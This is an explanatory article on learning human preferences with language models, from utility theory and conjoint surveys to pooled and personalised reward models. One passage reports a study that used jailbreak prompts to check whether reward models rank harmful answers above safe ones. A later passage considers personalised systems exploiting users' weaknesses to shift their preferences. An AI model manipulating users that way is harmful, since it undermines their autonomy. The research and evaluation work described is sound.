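# Learning complex human preferences with large language models, from text and from answers to questions

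## What a preference is and how it was measured before language models

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions or offering them choices. Health economists use it to value medical treatments, companies use it to design and price products, and political scientists use it to study what voters like in a candidate. Until recently, the answers mostly came in narrow formats, such as a pick between two options or a rating from 0 to 100. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also read someone's written description of what they want, ask about it and predict what that person would choose. It is much less clear whether they can do this well for preferences that depend on many considerations at once. The terms used to discuss that question come from the older methods, and the limits of those methods are the reason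 to look for an alternative.

### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, "Ana would rather live in this flat than in that one" reports a preference because it compares two options and attributes the comparison to someone. By contrast, "this flat is good" evaluates only one flat, and "this flat has two bedrooms" states a fact.

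Economists usually add two assumptions. Completeness means that for any two options Ana either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes flat 1 at least as much as flat 2, and flat 2 at least as much as flat 3, then she likes flat 1 at least as much as flat 3. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with A, a dealer can charge her ten cents to swap it for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to swap B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. People sometimes violate both assumptions, and some have no settled ranking of certain options, which is a problem for any method that assumes one.

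A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If Ana ranks flat 1 above flat 2 and flat 2 above flat 3, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and 100, 7 and 1 represent it equally well. Numbers used this way carry only ordinal information, which is the order of the options. Cardinal information also includes the sizes of the gaps between options, for example that moving from flat 3 to flat 2 would be worth twice as much to Ana as moving from flat 2 to flat 1. The zero point and unit of a cardinal scale are usually still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius.

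Cardinal information is hard to avoid when an option has several advantages and disadvantages. Whether a short commute makes up for a high rent depends on how much each matters, which separate rankings of commutes and rents don't show. Economists nonetheless spent decades trying to do without cardinal information. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should use only rankings. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to infer the strength of a preference from choices between gambles.

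A second old dispute is about which evidence to trust. Stated preferences are what people say they want, including what they say they would choose in a hypothetical situation. Revealed preferences are what their actual choices imply. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, and economists have remained suspicious of stated preferences since. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that the two kinds of evidence often diverge. For example, people may report that relationships matter more to them than income and still take the better-paid job. But choices can also mislead, since someone can believe that life is priceless and forget to wear a seatbelt. Economists who infer the value of a longer life from wages in dangerous jobs rely on workers who are unlike the general population,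 and who would have to judge small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. So a method that learns preferences from what people write cannot simply treat their behaviour as the correct answer.

### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks Ana to choose between living for ten years with chronic back pain and having an operation that either gives her ten years in full health or kills her at once. The interviewer varies the chance of survival until Ana finds the two options equally good. Utility is measured on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In the example in YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), an explainer from a health-economics consultancy, the person is indifferent when the chance of survival is 75%. The gamble then has a utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, and so does life with the illness, because the person finds the two options equally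 good.

The answer is a number on a scale where differences between values are meaningful, so a single series of questions yields cardinal information. The method relies on assumptions about how people handle risk. YHEC notes that respondents have to make sense of complex probabilities, and that any special liking for certainty distorts the result. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* provides evidence that this distortion is a serious concern. It compared the standard gamble with a variant in which both options carry a risk. The two procedures would produce the same scale if people followed von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but the standard gamble gave substantially higher utilities. This may be partly because people found the variant harder, but either way the number depends on how the interviewer asks the question.

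The time trade-off, an alternative used in health research, avoids probabilities by asking a person to compare some years in poor health with fewer years in full health. But both methods value one complete health state at a time, and there are many states. Even the simplified version of a standard health questionnaire used in *A new method for valuing health* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has 243, because it covers five dimensions, including mobility and pain, with three levels of severity for each. Researchers usually ask about some of the states and infer values for the rest, which requires a theory of how the dimensions combine.

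### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis builds that inference into the survey's design. A typical question might be: "Flat A costs €900 a month, is 40 minutes from work and has a balcony; flat B costs €1,100, is 15 minutes from work and has none. Which would you choose?" Rent, commute and balcony are attributes, and their possible values are levels. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the researcher draws the levels at random for each option and each respondent makes one or more such choices.

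Randomisation makes the balcony appear equally often with high and low rents and with long and short commutes, so any difference in how often flats with and without a balcony are chosen must come from the balcony. The analyst uses the choices to estimate how much each level contributes to the value of the whole, so the respondent never has to say how much a balcony matters. These contributions are usually called "part-worth utilities", the term used in *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026).

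Conjoint survey results often describe a population. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, explain that political scientists typically give each respondent around five tasks and report an effect averaged over all respondents and all combinations of the other attributes. A researcher can learn from such a survey that voters favour experienced candidates, for example, but still know very little about what any particular voter wants. Learning one person's part-worths requires either asking that person many more questions or using information about similar people.

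### Paired comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Many conjoint surveys use the simplest query, a paired comparison such as "Tea or coffee?", which is easier to answer than ranking a long list. A single answer gives only the order of the two options, not the strength of the preference, and it may be a mistake. To estimate a utility function from many answers, the analyst needs a model of how utilities produce choices, including mistaken ones.

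The standard rule is the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, write it in terms of utilities. If U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of two options, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(U(A)) / [exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))]

The predictions depend only on the gap between the two utilities, so adding 10 to every utility does not change them. With a gap of 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. They pick the better option 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Doubling every utility doubles the gaps, which makes the predicted choices more consistent. The unit of the scale is therefore, in effect, the amount of noise in the answers.

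This is how ordinal answers can yield cardinal information. If Ana picks tea over coffee 73 times in 100 and tea over cocoa 88 times in 100, the formula puts cocoa twice as far below tea as coffee is. The method works only if her choices are a little inconsistent. If she always picks tea over both, the analyst learns only that tea ranks above both, and a minimum size for each gap.

In practice the analyst uses the formula in reverse, to infer utilities from choices. Suppose the analyst starts with two guesses about Ana that seem equally likely, one that tea is better by 1 and the other that coffee is better by 1. She picks tea. That answer had a probability of 73% under the first guess and 27% under the second, so Bayes' rule (the rule for updating probabilities on evidence) now gives the first guess a probability of 73%. If she picks tea again in an independent comparison, it rises to 88%.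 The posterior is the set of probabilities assigned to all the candidate utility functions after the answers so far. Wang and colleagues stress that when the whole posterior is kept, one careless answer lowers the probability of the true utility function without ruling it out, whereas methods that discard every function that conflicts with an answer can discard the right one. The posterior also helps the analyst choose the next question, since some comparisons can be expected to reduce the uncertainty far more than others.

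### Why many dimensions are hard

Suppose Ana's choice of flat depends on ten attributes: rent, commute, size, noise, light, floor, outdoor space, heating, lease and neighbours. If each has three levels, there are 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible flats, and about 1.7 billion pairs to compare. Even the modest example in *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) has 108 possible options, which make 5,778 pairs.

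The usual escape is to assume that utility is additive, meaning that the value of a flat is the sum of the values of its parts. One level of each attribute can serve as the zero point, which leaves two values per attribute and 20 in all. Those 20 numbers score every one of the 59,049 flats. The saving comes entirely from the assumption that each attribute contributes the same amount whatever the others are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly calls the independence conditions behind it strong. A balcony may be worth a lot in a flat with no other outdoor space and almost nothing in one with a garden. Noise may not matter to Ana at all unless the bedroom faces the street. An additive function misses every such interaction, and putting interactions back in is expensive:

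| What the utility function allows for | Values to learn |
|---|---|
| Each attribute on its own | 20 |
| Also interactions between any two attributes | 200 |
| Also interactions among any three | 1,160 |
| Every combination separately | 59,048 |

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Ranking all 59,049 flats with no assumptions would therefore take at least 850,000 answers. If it is enough to place each of the additive function's 20 values in one of eight grades, that takes 60 bits, and so at least 60 answers. But an answer carries a full bit only if the person makes no mistakes and both replies were equally likely beforehand. Suppose Ana is equally likely, before she answers, to prefer either of two flats. If the gap between them is 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, her answer carries about 0.16 of a bit, and if the gap is 2, it carries less than half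 a bit. At 0.16 of a bit per answer, 60 bits would take a few hundred questions, which is more than most people will put up with.

Researchers disagree about how many attributes and questions respondents can handle. Brauner limits his survey platform to six attributes with at most four levels each, arguing that beyond six, respondents tire quickly and the required sample grows. *Optimal Paired Comparison Experiments for Second-Order Interactions* (2019) warns that choices among options with many attributes may not reflect people's actual preferences, and one common remedy is to let only some of the attributes differ in each question. Clayton and colleagues cite several studies in which adding attributes and tasks increased the burden on respondents only a little. Both can be true, since respondents can get through a long table easily by ignoring most of its rows. Even if respondents never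 tired, adding attributes would still increase the number of interactions to estimate.

Devlin and colleagues instead asked people for the weights directly. Interviewers in England had 76 people rate the improvement from extreme problems to no problems on each health dimension, with 100 for the most valuable improvement and lower ratings for the others. The respondents then divided 100 points between the two halves of each improvement, from extreme to moderate and from moderate to none. An algorithm could use these few ratings to score all 243 health states for each person. The interviewers also asked about interactions, for instance whether better mobility would be worth more to someone with no other problems or to someone who was also moderately anxious. This is feasible with five dimensions and a patient interviewer, but ten attributes would mean asking about 45 pairs. Still, the study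 shows that people can describe something useful about the structure of their own preferences, so researchers need not infer it only from choices.

### What changes when the person writes a sentence

Suppose Ana writes, "I work from home, so I don't mind where the flat is, as long as it's cheap and friends can still drop by." This is a different kind of evidence from a choice between flat A and flat B.

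The most obvious difference is that a single statement can apply to every option. When Ana says that the length of the commute hardly matters, this bears on all 59,049 flats. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. An expert writes down their priorities once, without making any pairwise choices, and a language model applies the statement to a whole collection of options. The collections range from 77 pairs of headphones to almost 5,000 university exam timetables. In one version, the model turns the statement into a weight for each numerical attribute, scores every option, examines the winner and revises the weights. In the other, it picks favourites from small random batches, then picks a winner from among them.

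Ana has also mentioned friends dropping by, which was not among the ten attributes. She could not have done so in a conjoint survey because, as Clayton and colleagues describe the method, the researcher chooses the attributes and their possible values in advance. The answers cannot reveal an important attribute that is missing from the list. A sentence can also express a preference that is not additive. For example, "I don't mind where it is, as long as friends can drop by" describes an interaction. The first version of Jovine and colleagues' system has to represent such statements as a linear formula over numbers, and the researchers checked how far the experts' rankings agreed with randomly drawn formulas of that kind. In three of the five tasks there was almost no agreement. Those three tasks also had the longest rankings, which would be the hardest to match with random formulas, so the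 result is weaker evidence against additive utility than it first appears.

However, "cheap" has no fixed scale. It might mean under €700 or below the average for the city, and it doesn't specify how much extra rent Ana would accept for a better flat. Philosophers have found the same problem with simpler words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two definitions of "good" in terms of preference, as better than its own negation or as better than something neutral, and they do not always agree. Even a comparison can be ambiguous when put into words. Someone who says she would rather have a dog than a cat may mean that she prefers having a dog and no cat to having a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. When someone chooses between two fully described options, it is clear what she was comparing.

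A more technical difficulty is updating the posterior. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence under each candidate utility function. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this probability for a paired comparison, but there is no ready formula for the probability that Ana would write her particular sentence if she had a given utility function. Two people with identical preferences may describe them quite differently. Ana did not mention noise, perhaps because she doesn't care about it, because she forgot, or because she assumed that nobody wants to live somewhere noisy. A language model has been trained on enough writing to make a decent guess at which explanation is most likely, but that guess is not a probability the analyst can check.

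These are differences in form, so experiments are needed to determine whether a model learns more from the breadth of a sentence than it loses from the vagueness.

### Embeddings and reward models

Such experiments often use embeddings and reward models. An embedding is the list of numbers, often thousands of them, that a language model uses to represent a text. Training tends to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, so "cheap flat near the station" and "low-rent apartment by the railway" have similar embeddings although they share hardly any words. Researchers can then fit a utility function to these numbers instead of a hand-made table of attributes, though a single number rarely corresponds to a recognizable attribute such as rent. A reward model is a model that scores the outputs of an AI system. People compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts the model to give higher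 scores to the outputs they chose, usually by making their choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is in effect a utility function over texts that learns which attributes matter during training.

### How to tell whether a prediction is good

The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of a person's new choices that a model predicts correctly. With two options, random guessing gives a match rate of about 50%. But if 80% of people prefer the same flat, a model can reach 80% by predicting that choice for everyone, without knowing anything about any individual.

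Correlation across people exposes this. It measures whether the model's predictions for different people rise and fall with their actual answers to a given question. A correlation of 1 means the two move in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated. The model that always gives the popular answer shows no correlation, because its predictions never vary. Conversely, a model can order people correctly but misjudge the level of everyone's answers, so both figures are useful.

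One person's answer also helps predict another's. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. When the two options are about equally popular, the correlation between two people's answers is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, here 61% minus 39%, or 0.22. A model of people's preferences should at least predict a person's answer better than a random stranger's answer does.

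People are also inconsistent in their own choices. When the same respondents saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time, a test–retest correlation of 0.49. In a study with 9,472 respondents, Clayton and colleagues found that people made the same choice about 75% of the time when they repeated an identical conjoint task moments later. The two tasks are not comparable in other ways, but the similar figures suggest that much of the inconsistency is noise in choosing, and that rather little of it comes from people changing their minds over a month.

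For this reason some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the person's own test–retest consistency. If the model matches 60% of Ana's choices and Ana matches 75% of her own, the result is 80%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that guesses at random would score 50 divided by 75, or 67%. The score can also exceed 100%. Suppose Ana has a settled preference in every case but gives the wrong answer about 15% of the time, independently on each occasion. Her two answers then agree about 75% of the time, because she can err on either occasion. A model that always predicted her settled preference would match about 85% of her answers and score roughly 114%.

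## Reward models trained on comparisons from many people

The reward model behind a chatbot usually learns from comparisons made by many people, called annotators. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model receives the prompt and the answers, but not the annotator's identity. If Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones, the model still gives each answer the same score for both of them.

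In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a score represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions she was following, or a lapse of attention. In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

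### What one score for everyone represents

Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and the annotator's choice between them. The network scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability for each possible choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the annotator made. If A scores 1 point more than B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when she chose B. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

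Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose A over B. Their comparisons raise A's score relative to B's, the other 40 lower it, and the gap settles at about 0.4, where the formula predicts a 60% chance of A. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators slightly preferred A but often chose B by mistake. The score therefore treats a firm disagreement between two groups as noise in a single person's choices.

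With more than two answers, the scores have to fit several percentages at once. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The answers then win the following shares of their comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

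The scores that minimise the loss are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B gets the highest score although most people prefer A to B. The model would predict that 58% of annotators choose B over A, when only 40% do.

The average in the last column is, up to rescaling, the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count if it is trained on unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, can give any option any score, and has a loss that penalizes large scores, which guarantees a unique solution. Real datasets are finite, their pairs are rarely a uniform sample, and a neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores. Training therefore only approximates these conditions, and a particular model's ranking may differ from the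 Borda ranking.

It's debatable whether B is the wrong winner, since nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. C's influence on the result is harder to defend. Without C in the dataset, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers the developers happened to include. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A wins.

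The scores rank options by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, but not if some options divide people more than others. In a small simulation by the same researchers, every option had a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the number was the option's utility for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either twice the number or zero, depending on a coin toss that the model did not receive. Average utility still rose with the number, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which puts an option at 0.9 level with one at 0.4.

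### Estimating a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a spread of utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts

P(A chosen over B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted chance of A is 92%. If both are 2, it drops to 64%. Training can therefore account for a divided vote by widening the spreads instead of pulling the means together. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced utility values. In both versions the spread represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it can remain wide however many comparisons there are.

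The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Mixing the halves hides which criterion the annotator used. To measure the effect, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in utility that the visible text explains. In the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. In the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method detected the mixing, but a developer with an unfamiliar dataset would find such a figure hard to interpret without others to compare it with, because 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other.

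They also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The "cautious" rows in the table rate each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
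|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed utility values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating the spread alone did not reduce the problem. Both new models did worse than the standard one until the researchers scored answers cautiously. Cautious scoring helped because the answers that people disagreed about in these data were often harmful. It could also lower the score of an answer with information about the Pell Grant, which students disagree about even though it harms none of them.

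The method has a more basic limit for learning what an individual wants, because a wide spread indicates that people disagree about an answer but not which side Ana is on. The hidden context in this test was the annotators' instructions, so the result doesn't establish that the method would find differences between people.

### How predictable the pooled labels are

The low accuracies in the table may also have causes other than hidden context. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models of various kinds on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF and tested them on 8,550 others. From the text alone, the models identified the chosen answer in 60% to 72% of pairs. Every model improved by 7 to 11 percentage points when it was also given four numbers for each answer: its length, a toxicity score, an indicator of whether it was a refusal, and its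 similarity in meaning to the prompt. The best accuracy rose from 72% to 83%.

All four numbers come from the text, and none contains anything about the annotator. So if the result is right, a good part of the original error arose because the models didn't use information they already had. There is some reason to doubt the result, because adding length alone raised the best model's accuracy by 3 points, a surprisingly large gain when the chosen answers are on average only 16 characters longer than the rejected ones. The remaining 17% may reflect disagreement, carelessness or something else that the models missed. Separating these would require knowing who made each comparison and having some annotators repeat theirs.

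### What comparisons leave out

Predicting every comparison perfectly would still not reveal how much each one matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always rank options correctly by their average utility from people's comparisons alone, however many it receives. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) showed that the problem arises even with only one person to satisfy.

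The proof uses two chatbots that differ on only two prompts, with each chatbot giving the better answer to one prompt. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they would label every pair of answers identically. But the first developer cares more about one prompt and the second cares more about the other, so they prefer different chatbots. An algorithm that receives only their labels must pick the same chatbot for both, so one developer gets the chatbot they like less.

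The Bradley–Terry formula infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that consistency is different from importance. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat these as equally large improvements. Preference datasets also usually contain each pair only once, which leaves no frequency to measure. Both points seem right to the extent that strength of preference is supposed to mean importance, which the formula can only measure indirectly, through noise.

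Whitfill and Slocum propose cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another. They asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer, and collected over 25,000 judgments. According to the annotators, judging a pair this way took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Training then makes the difference between the two answers' scores match the stated payment as closely as possible.

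In the most direct test, annotators judged answers to individual prompts and also said which of two simple models they preferred overall. The models differed on only three prompts, so people could compare them as a whole. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for training on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The same annotators supplied both the payments and the overall verdicts, and may have tried to be consistent. In a more realistic test with a full chatbot, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% for payments and 51.1% for comparisons. With more weight given to pairs with high payments, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on payments did worse on matters of style. It seems to have improved the chatbot's priorities without making it better at predicting choices in general.

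Payments would also help with the earlier example of answers A and B. If the 60% who prefer A would pay €1 for it and the 40% who prefer B would pay €5, the average benefit is €0.60 for A and €2 for B. If the amounts were swapped, A would have a much higher average benefit than B, although every comparison would be the same. But €5 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on a similar scale but also erases the difference between someone who cares a lot about these answers and someone who hardly cares. They can set this problem aside because they treat the preferences as those of a single developer, but a company serving millions of people would have to deal with it.

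### A reward model for each person

Another response is to score answers differently for each person. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do this with two networks. The first, an encoder, takes a few of Ana's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that stands for her hidden context. The second scores an answer using its text and a list drawn from that distribution. The networks are trained together to predict Ana's choices, with a penalty for distributions far from a common starting point, so that a few answers don't produce an extreme profile. The only extra information needed is which comparisons came from the same person. Because the distribution also represents uncertainty about Ana, the system can choose questions that are likely to reduce that uncertainty.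 Poddar and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones by 10–25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences.

Low-rank reward models make a stronger assumption, namely that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same few components:

r(Ana, answer) = w₁R₁(answer) + w₂R₂(answer) + … + w_K R_K(answer)

Suppose a long answer scores 2 on the first component and 0 on the second, while a short one scores 0 and 1. If Ana's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the long answer is worth 0.4 to her and the short one 0.8, so she prefers the short one. Ben's weights are the reverse, so the long answer is worth 1.6 to him and the short one 0.2, and he prefers the long one. In practice the components have no labels, and working out what they represent is a separate problem.

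In *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an embedding of 4,096 numbers represents each prompt and answer, so a separate linear reward model for Ana would need 4,096 weights. With ten shared components, she needs only ten weights. Bose and colleagues learn the components from one group of people, then freeze them and fit only the weights for each new person. They tried between 2 and 50 components and chose the number by testing on held-out data.

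Other low-rank methods differ mainly in how they find a new person's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) has the person compare one pair at a time, picks pairs whose outcome is uncertain, and updates the weights by logistic regression. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses an encoder similar to Poddar and colleagues' to infer the weights in a single step from a few examples.

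Bose and colleagues' published results for new people look impressive, but a flaw in their released code has since cast doubt on them:

| New people | Comparisons from each | Pooled model | Variational model | Low-rank model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated people with very diverse preferences | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| 20 annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
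| 643 participants in PRISM, an international survey | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The test on simulated people favors the method, because Bose and colleagues created them as weighted sums of ten existing reward models, which is the structure the method assumes. The PRISM result would matter most, because it concerns real people and uses only about four comparisons from each.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found the flaw when they tried to reproduce the work. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer from its punctuation. Once they corrected this, accuracy in their run fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model that supplied the embeddings. They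 say private correspondence with the original researchers indicates that the flaw affected the published accuracies.

They then ran a cleaner test of whether personal weights help. Their model splits each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation, so setting the deviations to zero shows what the personal part contributes. They fitted the model, with between 1 and 20 components, to 200 people in Community Alignment, a large preference dataset from five countries. The median number of comparisons per person was 225. The model reached 67% accuracy, 3 points above the off-the-shelf model, and setting all the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For 60 new people, personal weights learned from 5 comparisons were 1.2 points less accurate than the population's weights, and those learned from 50 comparisons were still no better than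 the population's. Personal weights gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

A null result could mean that the method cannot find personal differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on differences they had planted. On data from 60 artificial people with sharply different tastes, a single shared direction was right 52% of the time, while each person's own direction was right 91% of the time. When they planted opposing preferences in the PRISM embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences, even with as little data per person as PRISM provides.

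Individual differences in these datasets seem too weak, or too poorly captured by the embeddings, for this kind of model to use. The embeddings came from a reward model that produces a single score. That model may have discarded features that divide people because they were of little use for producing the score. Eldagla and colleagues used embeddings only from this model, so richer ones might change the result. For now, the best-controlled evidence does not support the claim that a few comparisons between chatbot answers are enough to personalise a reward model.

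### The dispute over pooled or personal rewards

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should personalise anyway. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a pooled model will favour directness and serve the minority poorly every time. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style at once is worse off still. It is hard to dispute Gârbacea's point that no way of combining such preferences is neutral, and the Borda count illustrates it well, since few developers chose it deliberately. Her claim that personalisation would serve minorities better without making anyone else worse off is less certain. She cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks, but Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest that such gains do not carry over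 easily to reward models trained on comparisons.

Gârbacea, who argues for personalization, also sets out the main objections to it. One is that society needs shared standards, because if everyone's chatbot behaves differently, it is hard to audit the system or hold its maker responsible. She replies with "bounded personalization", in which tone, format and level of detail adapt to the user while factual accuracy and protections against harm stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and require extra safeguards.

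Low-rank models make part of this reply more concrete than she does. In Bose and colleagues' version, a person's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If every shared component scores a safe answer above a harmful one, so does every mixture of them, and an auditor could check a few dozen components instead of millions of users. This guarantee disappears if weights can be negative, as in Eldagla and colleagues' model, where one person can penalise what another rewards. Negative weights help represent real disagreement, so there is a trade-off between fitting people closely and being able to audit the result.

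The objection about manipulation is harder to answer. A system that has learned Ana's values and weaknesses could use them to persuade her, or gradually shift her preferences towards whatever suits the system's owner. Gârbacea responds that pooled models manipulate people too, by making them more alike, and cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. But pushing everyone towards neutrality is different from designing an appeal around one person's fears. She is more convincing when she proposes that users be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them, and that independent auditors test it for manipulation.

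The Pell Grant shows how hard the boundary would be to draw. Gârbacea says a system may adapt emphasis, among other things, but whether a chatbot mentions financial aid is a matter of emphasis with serious consequences. A personal reward model could help a poorer student only if it had learned from her comparisons that she wants this information, or had inferred her income, which is the kind of sensitive inference Gârbacea warns about. The student could also write in her prompt that money is tight, and her income would then no longer be hidden context, because the reward model receives the prompt.

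## Finding which features of a choice mattered: the weights-to-words experiments

Even when a model's data labels a choice as Ana's, so that her identity is no longer hidden context, it doesn't include her reasons. Suppose a colleague has taken credit for her work, and she thinks it better to talk to him alone than to raise it at a team meeting. Talking to him alone is more private, less formal, kinder to him and less likely to settle the matter. One or more of these differences could explain her choice.

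Weights to words, a method published in July 2026, addresses this problem with a list of named preference dimensions, which are differences between options that people might care about. A language model writes the list, and a statistical model then uses it to explain each person's choices. Because the dimensions have names, the person can read the explanation and correct it. The researchers tested the method on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each experiment.

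### Why choices leave the reasons open

The researchers represent every option by an embedding of 4,096 numbers. In the simplest model of utility, each number gets a weight, and the chance that Ana picks one option over another depends on the weighted sum of the differences between the two options' numbers. One choice therefore provides evidence about the weights only along the direction in which its two options differ. Thirty choices cover at most thirty directions, which leaves at least 4,066 along which the weights could change by any amount without affecting how well the model fits those choices.

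The analyst still has to choose one set of weights, usually by penalising large ones. Suppose that talking to the colleague alone scores 1 point higher than the team meeting on both privacy and informality. A weight of 1 on privacy alone, a weight of 1 on informality alone, and a weight of 0.5 on each all make Ana's choice equally probable. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for each of the first two options and 0.5 for the third, so the model gives the two qualities equal weight. If Ana really cares only about privacy, the model can mispredict her choice when one option is more private and the other more informal. For example, it may score a confidential written complaint the same as a joke at the colleague's expense in front of everyone, although Ana clearly prefers the complaint.

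More data of the same kind may not help. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) proved that an algorithm that can't choose which comparisons it receives can still learn efficiently to predict further choices. But for many kinds of data, it can't recover the weights without strong assumptions, even if nobody makes a mistake. If the algorithm can select the questions, it can recover the weights too. In Ana's case, it could ask about two options that are equally informal but differ in privacy.

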